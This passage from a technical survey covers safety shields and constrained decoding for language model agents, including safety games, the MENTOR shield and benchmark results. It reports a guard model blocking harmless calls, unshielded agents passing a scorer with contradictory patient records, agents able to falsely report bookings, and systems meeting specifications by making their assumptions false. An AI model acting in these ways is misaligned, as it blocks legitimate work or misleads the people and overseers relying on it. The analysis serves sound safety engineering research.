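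Collura and colleagues compute the distances in advance for all stacks up to a chosen height. This took 0.42 seconds for temporal logic formulas with up to 50 nested parentheses, and three hours and 40 minutes for SQL with up to three nested queries, but it has to be done only once per grammar. While the model writes, the decoder discards every token whose distance no longer fits the remaining budget. It also adds tokens that the grammar suggests, including the first token of a known shortest ending, even if the model ranks that token low. So as long as the distance at the start fits the budget, at least one valid output always survives.

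Their distances are upper bounds, so a small value proves that an ending fits. The true distance may be shorter, because the shortest route may need a stack higher than the table covers. The decoder may therefore reject a request that it could have completed.

With a limit of 120 tokens, this decoder produced grammatical output in every test of JSON, SQL and temporal logic. It also helped Llama-3.1-8B write database queries that returned the right answer in 61.1% of cases, compared with 53.8% without constraints, but the time per query rose from 0.87 to 9.92 seconds. Collura and colleagues switched off parts of the method and found that most of the gain in correct answers came from beam search, which develops several candidate texts side by side. The guarantee of grammatical output did not depend on beam search.

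A filter's running time can also depend on how its grammar is written. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same language always give the same mask, but that computing it can take very different amounts of work. Their example is the language of all strings made of the letters a and b, where the mask never forbids either letter. One grammar builds a string one letter at a time, and a filter can follow it with a constant amount of work per token. Another describes any longer string as two shorter strings joined together. A filter that records every way of splitting the text then has to add t(t − 1)/2 new entries at token t, which is almost half a million at the thousandth token. Rewriting a grammar may save more time than buying faster hardware.

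### When no exact check exists

For programs, people often want rules about meaning as well as form. Nagy and colleagues call a prefix completable if at least one continuation satisfies the rule:

$$\mathrm{completable}(\omega, \Phi) \iff \exists\, \omega' : \Phi(\omega\omega')$$

Here ω is the prefix, ω′ is any further text, and Φ is the rule for finished texts. The definition depends only on whether the distance is finite, so the budget doesn't affect it.

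In ChopChop's introductory example, a model has to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and it has written "1+2". If a plus sign comes next, the 2 becomes a finished even number and no continuation can satisfy the rule. Another digit is still fine, because the 2 may grow into 221, and 1 + 221 is 222. ChopChop converts the prefix into a description of all the programs that could begin with it. User-written functions called pruners then remove the programs that break the rule. Here, one pruner removes sums that contain even numbers and another removes sums with odd totals. If any program remains, the prefix is completable. The set of possible programs is infinite, but it has a repeating structure (a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number), so a finite description with loops can represent it.

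Nagy and colleagues call such a checker sound if every prefix it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable prefix. Ligatti and colleagues used "sound" for monitors whose outputs obey the rule, whereas here the word applies to unfinished prefixes. An unsound checker accepts some dead ends, so the decoder may use up its time or tokens without finishing a program. ChopChop still doesn't return bad programs, because it tests each finished program first. An incomplete checker rejects some completable prefixes, so the model can't write the valid programs that begin with them.

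If the checker is complete, every valid program is at least as likely under top-k or top-p sampling with the filter as without it. This does not hold for greedy decoding, where one blocked token can keep the model from writing the program it would otherwise have written.

Whether a checker can be both sound and complete depends on the rule. Such checkers exist for finite automata and context-free grammars. For rules about meaning in general, no algorithm can correctly decide for every prefix whether a valid ending exists, even when checking a finished program is easy. An output budget of b tokens makes the problem decidable if an algorithm can judge finished texts, because it could try each of the finitely many endings that fit. In practice, even a few remaining tokens allow too many endings to try.

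Type safety, which rules out errors such as adding a number to a list, is one of the rules without a perfect checker. ChopChop allows every correctly typed program but fails to detect some dead ends. For example, it checks a function call's arguments only after the model has written the function's name. The name comes first in the text, so the checker misses little in practice.

Nagy and colleagues tested the type checker on 72 programming tasks at five temperature settings, for a total of 360 runs per model. CodeLlama-13B produced a program that compiled in 319 runs with the checker and in 259 without it. The other 41 runs with the checker failed, even though the checker accepts every prefix of a well-typed program in the supported part of the language. Each program had a time limit of 150 seconds, and the checks added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to the roughly 81 milliseconds the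 model needs to produce one.

### Keeping an ending in reserve

To stay out of dead ends, a decoder needs to know only one ending that fits. The decoder of Collura and colleagues already keeps one known ending available, but it depends on a table of distances for a context-free grammar. Zhang's accepting-path decoding applies the same idea to rules for which no such table exists.

The decoder always holds a complete ending in reserve. A component called the proposer builds endings from the obligations that the automaton has recorded. It adds a placeholder concept for each reference that still points to nothing, closes open quotation marks, and supplies any section that the graph still requires. The proposer may get this wrong, so the automaton reads each proposed ending token by token and confirms that it leads to an accepting state within the budget. Before the first token, the reserve is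 a minimal graph with a single placeholder concept. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The decoder looks at the tokens that the model ranks above the first token of the reserve, starting with the most probable. For each one it requests a verified ending that fits into the b − 1 tokens that would remain. It writes the first token for which the proposer supplies such an ending, and that ending becomes the new reserve.
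2. If no token qualifies, the decoder writes the first token of the reserve and keeps the rest.

In both cases the decoder again has a verified ending that fits the budget. So if the first reserve fits, every output is complete and well formed, and the decoder never deletes a token. When the proposer fails to find an ending that exists, the decoder rejects a token that the model ranked higher, but the guarantee still holds.

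The warning example works the same way. With four tokens left, the proposer can follow a hazardous step with the three-token ending "warning, end", which becomes the reserve. With three left, that ending would not fit after a hazardous step, so the decoder skips the step.

Zhang tested the method on a parsing task, using 1,132 English sentences and a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The guarantee covers only form, because the automaton checks whether a graph is well formed but not whether it captures the meaning of the sentence. The experiment did not test for harmful content. A separate measure, Smatch++, scores each graph from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one and gives incomplete graphs 0.

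| Decoder | Complete graphs, limit 68 | Score, limit 68 | Complete graphs, limit 78 | Score, limit 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local mask | 1,058 | 86.27 | 1,096 | 89.28 |
| New search for an ending at every step, no reserve | 1,131 | 91.26 | 1,130 | 91.61 |
| Local mask with rollback | 1,132 | 91.27 | 1,132 | 91.69 |
| Accepting-path decoding | 1,132 | 91.33 | 1,132 | 91.72 |

Accepting-path decoding scored 5.05 points higher than the local mask at a limit of 68 tokens and 2.44 points higher at 78. The entire gain came from graphs that the local mask had cut off, 74 at the lower limit and 36 at the higher one. On the other graphs, the average effect was very slightly negative. At 68 tokens, the method replaced the model's first choice in only 316 of 50,442 decisions, typically when it had no tokens to spare. At 320 tokens, the local mask completed all but two graphs, which left almost no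 room for improvement.

Rollback scored nearly as well, but it had to delete 567 tokens at the limit of 68 and 300 at the limit of 78, including up to 27 from a single output. This matters if a reader or another program has already received the deleted tokens.

A simpler design stops the model a fixed number of tokens early and uses the reserved tokens to close the graph. With 16 reserved tokens, the best setting in a separate run of the experiment, this design scored 1.47 and 0.72 points below accepting-path decoding and put placeholders into 162 and 81 graphs. For the sentence "Tom shook everybody's hands", with a limit of 58 tokens, decoding with the local mask stopped partway through the entry for "hand". The fixed reserve stopped the model earlier and inserted a question mark, while accepting-path decoding kept more of the model's own graph and closed it within the limit.

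A fixed reserve works well when every ending is short. Zhang repeated the experiment on 1,898 graphs in another notation, AMR, where closing an unfinished graph mostly meant adding brackets and never took more than eight tokens, compared with up to 40 in the first notation. Accepting-path decoding gained 6.44 and 3.20 points over the local mask, but a fixed reserve of eight tokens came within 0.06 points of it. A shield whose only ending is a standard refusal would resemble the AMR case, so a fixed reserve may be enough.

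Another option is to let the model write freely and try again after a failure. Zhang found that this works well for a strong model and badly for a weak one, because failures cluster on the same inputs. After training on 600 graphs, the model produced an invalid graph in 55% of attempts at a generous limit. If the attempts had been independent, all eight would have failed for fewer than 1% of sentences, but they failed for 10.2%. With the full training set the figure was 0.4%, and choosing the most probable valid graph from eight attempts came within 0.2 points of accepting-path decoding.

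In the last test, Zhang simulated a poor proposer by withholding a quarter, half or three quarters of all new endings after the first, at the limit of 68 tokens. The decoder that searched again at every step and kept no reserve completed 799, 572 and 344 of the 1,132 graphs. Accepting-path decoding completed all of them each time, but its score fell from 91.33 to 56.38, 43.92 and 37.16 because it had to follow its reserve where the model would have written something better.

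## When users and tools respond

The methods so far ensure that an acceptable ending remains possible and rely on the decoder to write it if necessary. This works when the model writes all the text itself. But an agent that books travel writes a tool call, waits, and continues from the tool's reply. The shield can't choose that reply, so an ending that depends on "seats available" is useless if the tool returns "sold out". The agent therefore needs a next call that leaves it able to follow the rule whatever the tool returns.

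### A game against the replies

*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) defines a safety game as a graph of positions, each owned by one of two players. The owner of the current position chooses the next move. The first player wins if the game never enters an unsafe position and loses otherwise. For a shielded language model, the agent is the first player, and users and tools together are the second, usually called the environment. The shield can't count on a favourable reply from them, even if they aren't hostile.

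A tool replies only to a complete call, so a whole call can be treated as one move. Only the model writes during the call, so the single-writer distance calculation covers the tokens within it.

The central step in solving the game is the controllable predecessor. For any set X of positions, it finds those from which the agent can make sure that the next position is in X:

$$\mathrm{CPre}(X) = \{v \in V_{\text{agent}} : \text{some move leads into } X\} \,\cup\, \{v \in V_{\text{env}} : \text{every reply leads into } X\}$$

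The agent needs one good move, but every reply has to be harmless. The calculation starts with all positions outside the unsafe set U and repeatedly removes those from which the agent might be forced out:

$$W_0 = V \setminus U, \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i \cap \mathrm{CPre}(W_i)$$

The computation stops when a round removes nothing, and the positions that remain form the winning region. This region is called a greatest fixed point because it is the largest set of safe positions in which the agent can stay forever. Hsain and Almuhammadi compute its complement by growing the unsafe set backwards, in time proportional to the number of positions and moves. A classical shield allows every move that stays in the region, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the maximally permissive winning strategy.

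### Paying for the hotel first

Suppose an agent arranges a trip under the rule that a session must never end with the hotel paid for and no flight booked. The hotel gives no refunds. If a flight search finds seats, the agent immediately books one, then books the hotel if it hasn't already paid for it.

| State | Who moves | Where the moves lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing booked | Agent | Search for flights: 2. Pay for the hotel: 3 |
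| 2. Search running, nothing paid | Tool | Seats: 5. Sold out: 5 |
| 3. Hotel paid, no search yet | Agent | Search for flights: 4. End the session: 6 |
| 4. Search running, hotel paid | Tool | Seats: 5. Sold out: 6 |
| 5. Session over, rule kept | Nobody | Stays in 5 |
| 6. Session over, hotel paid, no flight | Nobody | Stays in 6 |

Only state 6 is unsafe, so the calculation starts with states 1 to 5. The first round removes state 4, because the reply "sold out" leads to state 6. State 3 stays for now, because the agent can still move to state 4, which was in the set when the round began. The second round removes state 3, because both of its moves now lead outside the set. State 1 stays because the agent can search first. The third round removes nothing, so the winning region is {1, 2, 5}.

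In state 1, the shield therefore forbids the payment and allows the search. The payment breaks no rule by itself, and an acceptable ending is still possible after it if the tool finds seats. A check that treated the tool's reply as text the model writes would allow the payment.

Alshiekh and colleagues found the same pattern in the game for their water tank, which has 602 states. In one state, the shield forbids closing the valve, although the water level might hold steady and closing it would then do no harm, because the shield has to account for every change in level that its model of the tank permits.

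### When no shield exists

If the user had already paid for the hotel, the session would start in state 3, outside the winning region, and no shield could guarantee the rule. As Hsain and Almuhammadi point out, this proves that no such shield exists, not just that the search failed to find one, because one of the two players in a finite safety game always has a winning strategy. A specification is called unrealizable when the system has no winning strategy.

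The reason can be hard to see in a long specification. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for a short sequence of environment moves that defeats every possible response. In their example, the environment picks a whole number x at each turn and the system answers with a whole number y. If x is less than 2, y must be greater than 1 on the next turn. If x is 2 or more, y must be less than x on the same turn. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the system has no valid answer on the second turn, because no whole number is greater than 1 and less than 2. Their program finds such sequences by writing out the specification for a fixed number of turns and using a solver to check whether some sequence of environment moves violates it whatever the system does.

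One remedy is to change the rule, for instance by requiring refundable hotels. Another is to assume that some replies never occur. If flights to this destination never sell out, the move from state 4 to state 6 disappears, and the winning region grows to states 1 to 5. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that removing environment moves never shrinks the region. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) addresses how to find assumptions that make an unrealizable specification realizable while restricting the environment as little as possible.

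The guarantee then has the form "if the assumptions hold, the rule holds", so it no longer applies once an assumption fails. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, any behaviour outside the model of the environment counts as a win for the system. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight controller designed for fewer than 100 aircraft arriving at once. If too many arrive, the controller may stop serving aircraft altogether and still satisfy its specification. A system can also satisfy its specification by making the assumption false. The paper compares this to a coach who promises to win unless a player gets injured, and then injures a player.

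Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when an assumption fails. A mine pump had to run when the water was high and stay off when methane was present, and the specification assumed that the two never coincided. A learning agent with a fixed shield had a success rate of 100% in training, where the assumption held, and 0% in deployment, where it did not. Their adaptive shield detected the failure and rewrote the specification so that the pump had to run only when there was no methane. This kept the success rate at 100%, but the test measured success against the rewritten specification, which no longer required the pump to run whenever the water was high.

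An agent outside the winning region should rarely give up. In state 3 it should still search for a flight, because the tool may well find one. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues discuss strategies that keep trying in such states, and controllers that call a human operator several steps before a possible violation. An agent could likewise ask its user before making a payment it can't reverse.

### Safe but stuck

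An agent can stay in the winning region without ever completing the task. Suppose the agent in state 1 could also check the weather and return to state 1. It could do this forever without breaking the rule. Georgescu and colleagues state this limit for their own shield, which ensures that the agent can always still reach its goals but doesn't make it do so.

Language model agents can get stuck when a guard blocks their calls. *MENTOR* reports a flight-booking task in which DynaGuard, a guard that is itself a language model, blocked 50 calls in a row by the agent Gemma 4, including harmless lookups. The guard required the agent to get the user's confirmation first, although the company's manual did not require this for the task, and the agent kept cycling through the same three calls. In another task, a user asked for business class on a short flight without the urgent reason that the manual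 requires. A rule-based guard, AgentSpec, correctly blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy class instead, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight.

Adding "the agent must book a flight" to the specification can make it unrealizable, since the tool may always return "sold out". If the manual lets the agent give up in that case, the specification has to allow it too.

In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) enforce progress for simulated robots by marking moves in the game graph. The robot may never take an unsafe move, and it may take certain others only a limited number of times. A third kind of mark covers groups of moves that lead towards a goal. If the robot keeps returning to a place where such a move is available, it must eventually take one. The shield sets the probability of unsafe moves to zero. Each time the robot passes up a move towards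 the goal, the shield makes that move more likely at the next opportunity, and it removes the alternatives once their probabilities fall below a threshold.

Anand and colleagues prove that every run that starts in the winning region then satisfies the whole specification, including the goals. The proof requires a known game graph and a robot that gives every available move some probability. It also concerns endless runs, so an agent limited to 40 tool calls may run out before it makes the useful move.

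### MENTOR: from a manual to a shield

MENTOR, released in October 2026, adapts this method to language models that follow written procedures. Its running example is a travel manual with three rules. The agent must check the distance before any booking. It may not book flights under 500 km. It may book business class only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

Three language model agents first turn the manual into a formal specification. One translates the rules, and another writes sample sequences of calls and replies and labels each as allowed or forbidden. An ordinary program compares these labels with the results of applying the specification. Where they differ, the first agent revises the specification or contests the label, and the third settles any remaining disputes. The loop ends when the specification and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds.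 Agreement suggests that the translation is good but doesn't prove it, because both agents may have misread the manual in the same way.

The order of calls goes into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. For a trip from x to y, slightly simplified, the first two rules and the task itself become

$$\neg\,\mathrm{book}(x,y)\;\mathbf{W}\;\mathrm{check}(x,y)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\bigl(\mathrm{short}(x,y) \to \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\mathrm{fly}(x,y)\bigr)$$

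$$\mathbf{F}\,\mathrm{booked}(x,y)$$

The first formula forbids booking until the agent has checked the distance. In the second, **G** means "at all times from now on", so one reply with a short distance rules out flights on that route for the rest of the session. In the third, **F** means "eventually", so a confirmed booking must follow. Each route has its own copy of the formulas, because otherwise a short trip to one city would forbid flights to every other city.

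The rule about business class concerns the content of a call, which can be any text or number. MENTOR writes the rule as a separate constraint, and a solver checks the proposed call against it. If the call fails, the solver can find values that would pass.

A program then converts the temporal formulas into a game between the agent and its tools. Each position records what the rest of the session must still satisfy. At every position where the agent moves, the program marks a tool as unsafe if calling it would break a requirement immediately or make a violation unavoidable, and as progressing if calling it would bring an open duty closer to completion. The call that ends the session, "done", is unsafe while the booking is still open and becomes progressing once the tool has confirmed the booking.

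This happens once per manual. During a session, a language model called the labeler translates the user's request and the tools' replies into events. For example, if the distance tool returns a sentence giving the distance between Toronto and Chicago as 700 km, the labeler outputs the event "distance is at least 500 km", and the shield moves to the matching position.

The shield can then act in two ways. The prompt shield works with any agent. It blocks an unsafe call and returns a message with the rule and a call to make instead. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance between the two cities, the message directs it to check the distance. After an allowed call, the shield adds a reminder of any duties the agent has not yet met.

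The token shield also edits the next-token distribution, so it needs access to that distribution. Tool names can begin with the same tokens, such as "book_flight" and "book_train". Once the distance is known to be short, flights are forbidden but trains are not, so the mask must leave "book_" available and remove only the tokens that continue to "flight". In general, it removes a token only if every tool name that could still follow is unsafe. For arguments such as the travel class, it removes only tokens that would complete a forbidden value.

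The shield also boosts tokens that continue a progressing call. Before rescaling, the new weight of a token τ is

$$\tilde p(\tau) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \tau \text{ is masked} \\ p(\tau) + \eta\, b_\tau & \text{if } \tau \text{ is boosted} \\ p(\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here η is the strength of the boost, 0.5 in the experiments. The counter b starts at 1 for each progressing call and rises at every step where the agent doesn't make that call. If the model gives probability 0.1 to the only boosted token and the shield masks nothing, the boost raises this to 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.40 at the first step, then to 0.55 and 0.64 at the next two steps if the agent keeps doing something else. Unlike a plain mask, the boost deliberately changes the ratios between permitted tokens.

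### Text feedback against token masking

The main results come from four domains of MANTRA, a benchmark by the same research group, and two domains of another benchmark, AgentOrca. Each domain has a manual, tools and between 39 and 57 tasks. Every agent tried each task five times. Pass^5 measures the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded, so an agent gets no credit for a task if it succeeds only four times.

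The prompt shield raised the score of GPT-5.4 mini from 62% to 77% in MANTRA's Operations domain and from 34% to 61% in its airline domain. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, rising from 64% to 72% in Operations and from 55% to 64% in the airline domain. With the prompt shield, the small open model Gemma 4 reached 77% in Operations, well above the other two models without a shield.

The next table compares the two shields on MANTRA. Each cell gives the Pass^5 scores in per cent, first with the prompt shield and then with the token shield. GPT-4.1 was the labeler throughout.

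| Domain | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 21 / 38 | 64 / 55 | 70 / 66 | 77 / 57 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 9 / 42 | 77 / 37 | 65 / 58 | 79 / 65 |
| Retail | 18 / 30 | 26 / 40 | 39 / 18 | 25 / 25 |
| Airline | 36 / 57 | 57 / 61 | 64 / 55 | 66 / 50 |

The standard errors are 4 to 8 points, so small differences mean little. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, did better with the token shield in all four domains, but the other three models usually did better with text alone. The token shield gives the same written advice after each call, so adding the mask and the boost usually made results worse for those three. *MENTOR* attributes the success of text to the agents' ability to act on feedback. It doesn't establish why masking hurt them, though Gemma 4 proposed 10.5 calls per task in Operations with the token shield and 6.1 with the prompt shield.

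In one task, Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient with low magnesium and check the food inventory before handing anything out. With no shield, the agent gave the patient milk without checking. The prompt shield blocked this call and prompted the agent to check the inventory, but the agent listened to the patient, tried to speak to the head doctor, repeated the blocked call, and never treated the patient. The token shield masked the call for giving food and boosted the inventory check. The agent then checked, found cheese, and gave it to the patient.

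Llama had done better with the token shield elsewhere, but on AgentOrca it did better with text. It scored 76% in banking and 85% in healthcare with text, compared with 43% and 59% with the token shield, and completed no task reliably without a shield. The other three models also did better with text in both domains.

Guards that mainly block were less useful. On single attempts in Operations, Gemma 4 succeeded 63% of the time without a guard, 39% with DynaGuard, 69% with AgentSpec and 84% with MENTOR's prompt shield. With Qwen3.6, AgentSpec beat MENTOR by 84% to 79%, but it used rules that MENTOR's translation loop had written.

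The size of the gains is less certain than these figures suggest. Qwen3 without a shield scored 45% in Operations in one set of results and 28% in another, a gap as large as many of the improvements. The evaluation also exposed a fault in a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, whose scorer ignores the arguments of tool calls. Among the patient-intake runs that the scorer marked as successful, 68% of those by unshielded Qwen3 registered a patient with details that contradicted the agent's own lookups, compared with none of those with the prompt shield.

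### Where the guarantee stops

If the labeler makes an error, the shield tracks the wrong position in the game. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, Qwen3's chance of succeeding three times out of three was 80% with GPT-4.1 as the labeler. With open models not specifically trained for labeling, it was between 2% and 7%, which was worse than with no shield. With a small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it was 68%.

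The choice of model to translate the manual into a specification also matters. On the same measure in Operations, Qwen3 scored 64% with a specification written by Claude Opus 5 and 34% with one written by the weaker Qwen3.8. A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one, because the shield allows the forbidden call without any sign of trouble.

The token shield can also let through unsafe combinations of arguments because it checks each argument separately. For example, if business class is allowed on one route but forbidden on another, the shield can accept business class and then the forbidden route. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again before executing it. The mask and boost must also match each model's tokenizer and tool-call format, or the output can be garbled.

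The shield blocks "done" while a duty is still open, but on MANTRA it stops doing so after 25 tool calls to keep a stuck agent from running on. The shield therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its duties.

MENTOR controls only tool calls. The agent can obey every rule about bookings and still tell the user that a flight is confirmed when it isn't. In these tests, the user stated the task at the start, and all later responses came from tools. A user who keeps replying can change the task partway through, and the specification would have to cover that too.

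## Acting before or after the model chooses a token

A preemptive shield removes forbidden tokens before the model chooses one, while a post-posed shield corrects the model's choice afterward. For a single token, both can give exactly the same output probabilities, but one may need thousands of times as many checks as the other.

### Two shields from one winning region

Alshiekh and colleagues build both kinds of shield from the same safety game. The preemptive shield outputs a list of all safe actions, while the post-posed shield receives the agent's pick and outputs a single action. Slightly simplified, its output for a pick a in position g is

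$$\lambda(g, a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta(g, a) \in W \\ a' & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where δ(g, a) is the position that a leads to, W is the winning region, and a′ is an "arbitrary but fixed" action that stays inside it. The definition doesn't require a′ to be a good action. A text shield that replaced every forbidden word with a comma would satisfy it, as long as the comma never led out of the winning region.

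To give the agent more influence, Alshiekh and colleagues let it rank several actions. The shield picks the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes its own choice only if all the ranked actions are unsafe. In their view, the main advantage of post-posed shields is that they suit agents that have finished learning, because such an agent needs no information about the shield. Most deployed language models have also finished learning.

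The earlier steps of the construction are the same for preemptive and post-posed shields. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build a shield from a model of the environment learned while the agent trains. Their shield is preemptive, and they note that a post-posed one would be straightforward.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks. Computing the shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less.

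| Task | Rule | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visits marked areas in a 9 × 9 grid | Never hit a wall; never stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot shares a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Never hit a wall or the opponent | No violations |
| Car drives around a block | Never hit a wall | No crashes; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
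| Submarine in the video game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is enough oxygen | No violations, similar performance |
| Valve of the hot water tank | Never overflow or run dry; wait three seconds between switches | Same final performance, reached much sooner |

The results mainly compare shielded agents with unshielded ones, so they don't show which placement is better. They suggest that the choice of replacement action matters. In the larger grid, only one agent found the best route. It ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. Agents that proposed a single action found a worse route.

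### Converting one kind into the other

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* shows how to turn each kind of shield into the other. To get a preemptive shield from a post-posed one, list all the choices that the post-posed shield would leave unchanged:

$$\mathrm{pre}(h) = \{\, d : \mathrm{post}(h, d) = d \,\}$$

Here h is the history so far and d is the agent's choice. In the other direction, the new post-posed shield passes every choice on the list and replaces all others. The list doesn't determine the replacement, so the designer has to supply one.

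Suppose two shields forbid the same insults, but one replaces an insult with the model's next-best word and the other ends the answer with a refusal. Both convert to the same preemptive shield because they leave the same choices unchanged, so the original replacement can't be recovered from the preemptive shield. The paper's convention for choosing a replacement is to set the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescale the rest, or to pick uniformly among the safe actions if they all have zero probability.

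This is the masking formula again, because in this paper a choice is a whole probability distribution over actions. The usual token mask is therefore both preemptive, because it acts before the decoder draws a token, and post-posed, because it acts after the model has computed its probabilities. The agents in Alshiekh and colleagues' work receive the list of safe actions. A language model normally receives no such list, so it computes the same probabilities for a given prefix whether or not a mask follows.

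### Redrawing gives the masked distribution

Instead of masking the vocabulary, a decoder can draw a token, check it, and draw again from the same distribution if the token fails. Let P(v) be the model's probability for a permitted token v, and let Z be the total probability of all permitted tokens, as before. The decoder ends up with v on draw k if the first k − 1 draws all failed, which has probability (1 − Z)^(k−1), and draw k then gives v. Adding up over all k gives

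$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-Z)^{k-1} P(v) = \frac{P(v)}{Z}$$

This is exactly the probability that v has under the mask. The equality requires independent draws and a Z above zero.

Substitution doesn't have this property. In the earlier example, the rule forbade the first of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The method determines which tokens receive the forbidden token's 0.6.

| When the decoder draws the forbidden token | Second token | Third token |
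|---|---|---|
| Redraw until a token passes (same as the mask) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Substitute the most probable permitted token | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Substitute a permitted token at random | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Always substitute the third token | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The model gave the second token three times the probability of the third. Replacing a forbidden token with the most probable permitted one raises that ratio to nine, so the text becomes more predictable than it would be under the model's own sampling.

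*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists random substitution as one of the standard options for control tasks, where it encourages a learning agent to explore. In text, it would insert a random word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Another option in control is projection, which picks the safe action closest to the rejected one. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable distance may not exist when actions are separate items rather than numbers, and tokens are such items.

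With greedy decoding, substituting the most probable permitted token gives the same result as masking, because a greedy decoder under a mask picks that token. The two methods differ only when the decoder samples.

Redrawing single tokens also has the mask's weaknesses. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that constraining each token distorts the model's relative probabilities among valid texts. Discarding invalid texts and starting again preserves those probabilities, but each failure wastes an entire text. Their method reduces this waste by recording invalid beginnings and subtracting their probability from later draws, so the decoder never draws the same invalid beginning twice.

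### The cost of a draw and the cost of a mask

The number of draws is random, with a mean of 1/Z. If permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.05, the decoder needs 20 draws on average. But it will often need more, because the chance that 20 draws all fail is

$$(1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The decoder must allow for 90 draws to have a 99% chance of finding a permitted token. If it gives up after 20 draws and emits a refusal, it will refuse more than a third of the time at such a step, even though permitted tokens exist. If it instead builds the full mask after 20 failed draws, the output distribution stays exact.

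Redrawing doesn't require running the model again, because the model has already computed the distribution. The extra time goes to checking tokens. Building a full mask by testing every token takes 100,000 checks for a vocabulary of that size. If the checker were a small neural network that took 10 milliseconds per candidate, choosing one token would take 0.2 seconds with 20 draws and nearly 17 minutes with the full mask. On average, plain redrawing needs more checks than the mask only when Z is below one in 100,000.

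Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, improve on plain redrawing by removing each rejected token from later draws. The output distribution stays the same, because removing a forbidden token never changes the ratios between permitted ones. The decoder also can't need more checks than the vocabulary has tokens. The expected number of rejections is

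$$\sum_{x \text{ forbidden}} \frac{P(x)}{P(x) + Z}$$

so a forbidden token adds much to the cost only if its own probability is close to Z or above it. Suppose again that Z is 0.05. If a single forbidden token holds the other 0.95, the decoder rejects it at most once and needs about two checks instead of 20. If 95 forbidden tokens hold 0.01 each, it still needs about 17. Removal therefore helps most when the model strongly prefers a few forbidden tokens.

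Lipkin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to write strings that match more than 400 patterns. Full masking took 6.91 seconds per string and redrawing with removal took 0.13 seconds, compared with 0.10 seconds for the model without constraints. Redrawing typically checked only two or three tokens per step. Both methods produced matching strings almost every time (98% and 99%), as expected, since they sample the same distribution. Full masking was so much slower because the program had to test every token separately. For finite automata and many grammars, other programs can produce the whole mask with far less computation.

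### Masking only after the first mistake

With greedy decoding, a shield can intervene even later. The decoder can generate the entire text without a mask and then check it. If any token fails the check, the decoder keeps everything before the first rejected token and continues from there with the mask on. Zhang proves that, whether or not a token is rejected, the final text is identical to what the masked decoder would have generated.

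Both decoders write the same prefix up to the first rejected token, because the model's top choice at each earlier step is permitted and is therefore also the top choice among the permitted tokens. From there they do the same computation. The proof requires identical model scores in both runs and a fixed rule for breaking ties. Zhang states the result for a local mask, but the proof works for any mask that depends only on the prefix and the remaining budget, including a budget mask.

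For sampling, both decoders produce the same text if they use the same random numbers in a suitable way. This doesn't hold for beam search, where a forbidden candidate text can push out a permitted one that the masked decoder would have kept, before any check takes place.

Zhang compared the two procedures on 3,396 outputs from parsers with different amounts of training. The mask rejected nothing in 2,960 of them, and the two procedures gave identical outputs. Of the other 436, all but seven matched up to the first rejected token. Those seven differed one token earlier, because two tokens had almost the same score and separate runs ranked them differently.

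The saving depends on how often the model makes mistakes. The local mask made decoding about 30 to 40% slower, but only 4.4% of the best-trained parser's test outputs contained an error. With lazy masking, as Zhang calls this method, the other 95.6% only need a check. But the decoder has to hold back text until the check, or it may have to withdraw words a reader has already seen.

### Agents that train with their shield

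In control tasks, an agent's performance can depend heavily on whether it trained with its shield. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares "pre-shielding", which limits the agent's options from the start of training, with "post-shielding", which corrects a fully trained agent. The two methods therefore differ both in whether the shield acts before or after each choice and in whether the agent has trained with it.

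The experiments covered five tasks: a random walk, a bouncing ball, a car that follows another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. Each setting was trained and evaluated ten times, with 1,000 simulated runs per evaluation. Overall, the agents that trained with the shield did better. In the car task, their average cost was 6,912, compared with 11,371 for agents that were shielded only after training, with the shield choosing a random safe action whenever it intervened.

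Better replacements closed little of this gap. Choosing the replacement with the lowest expected cost reduced the total to 10,768, but the shield then intervened 17.4 times instead of 13.5. Choosing replacements to minimise interventions reduced them to 11.4 but raised the cost to 11,791. Better replacements probably helped so little because an agent trained without a shield learns a strategy that relies on unsafe actions, and correcting these one at a time doesn't turn it into a good safe strategy.

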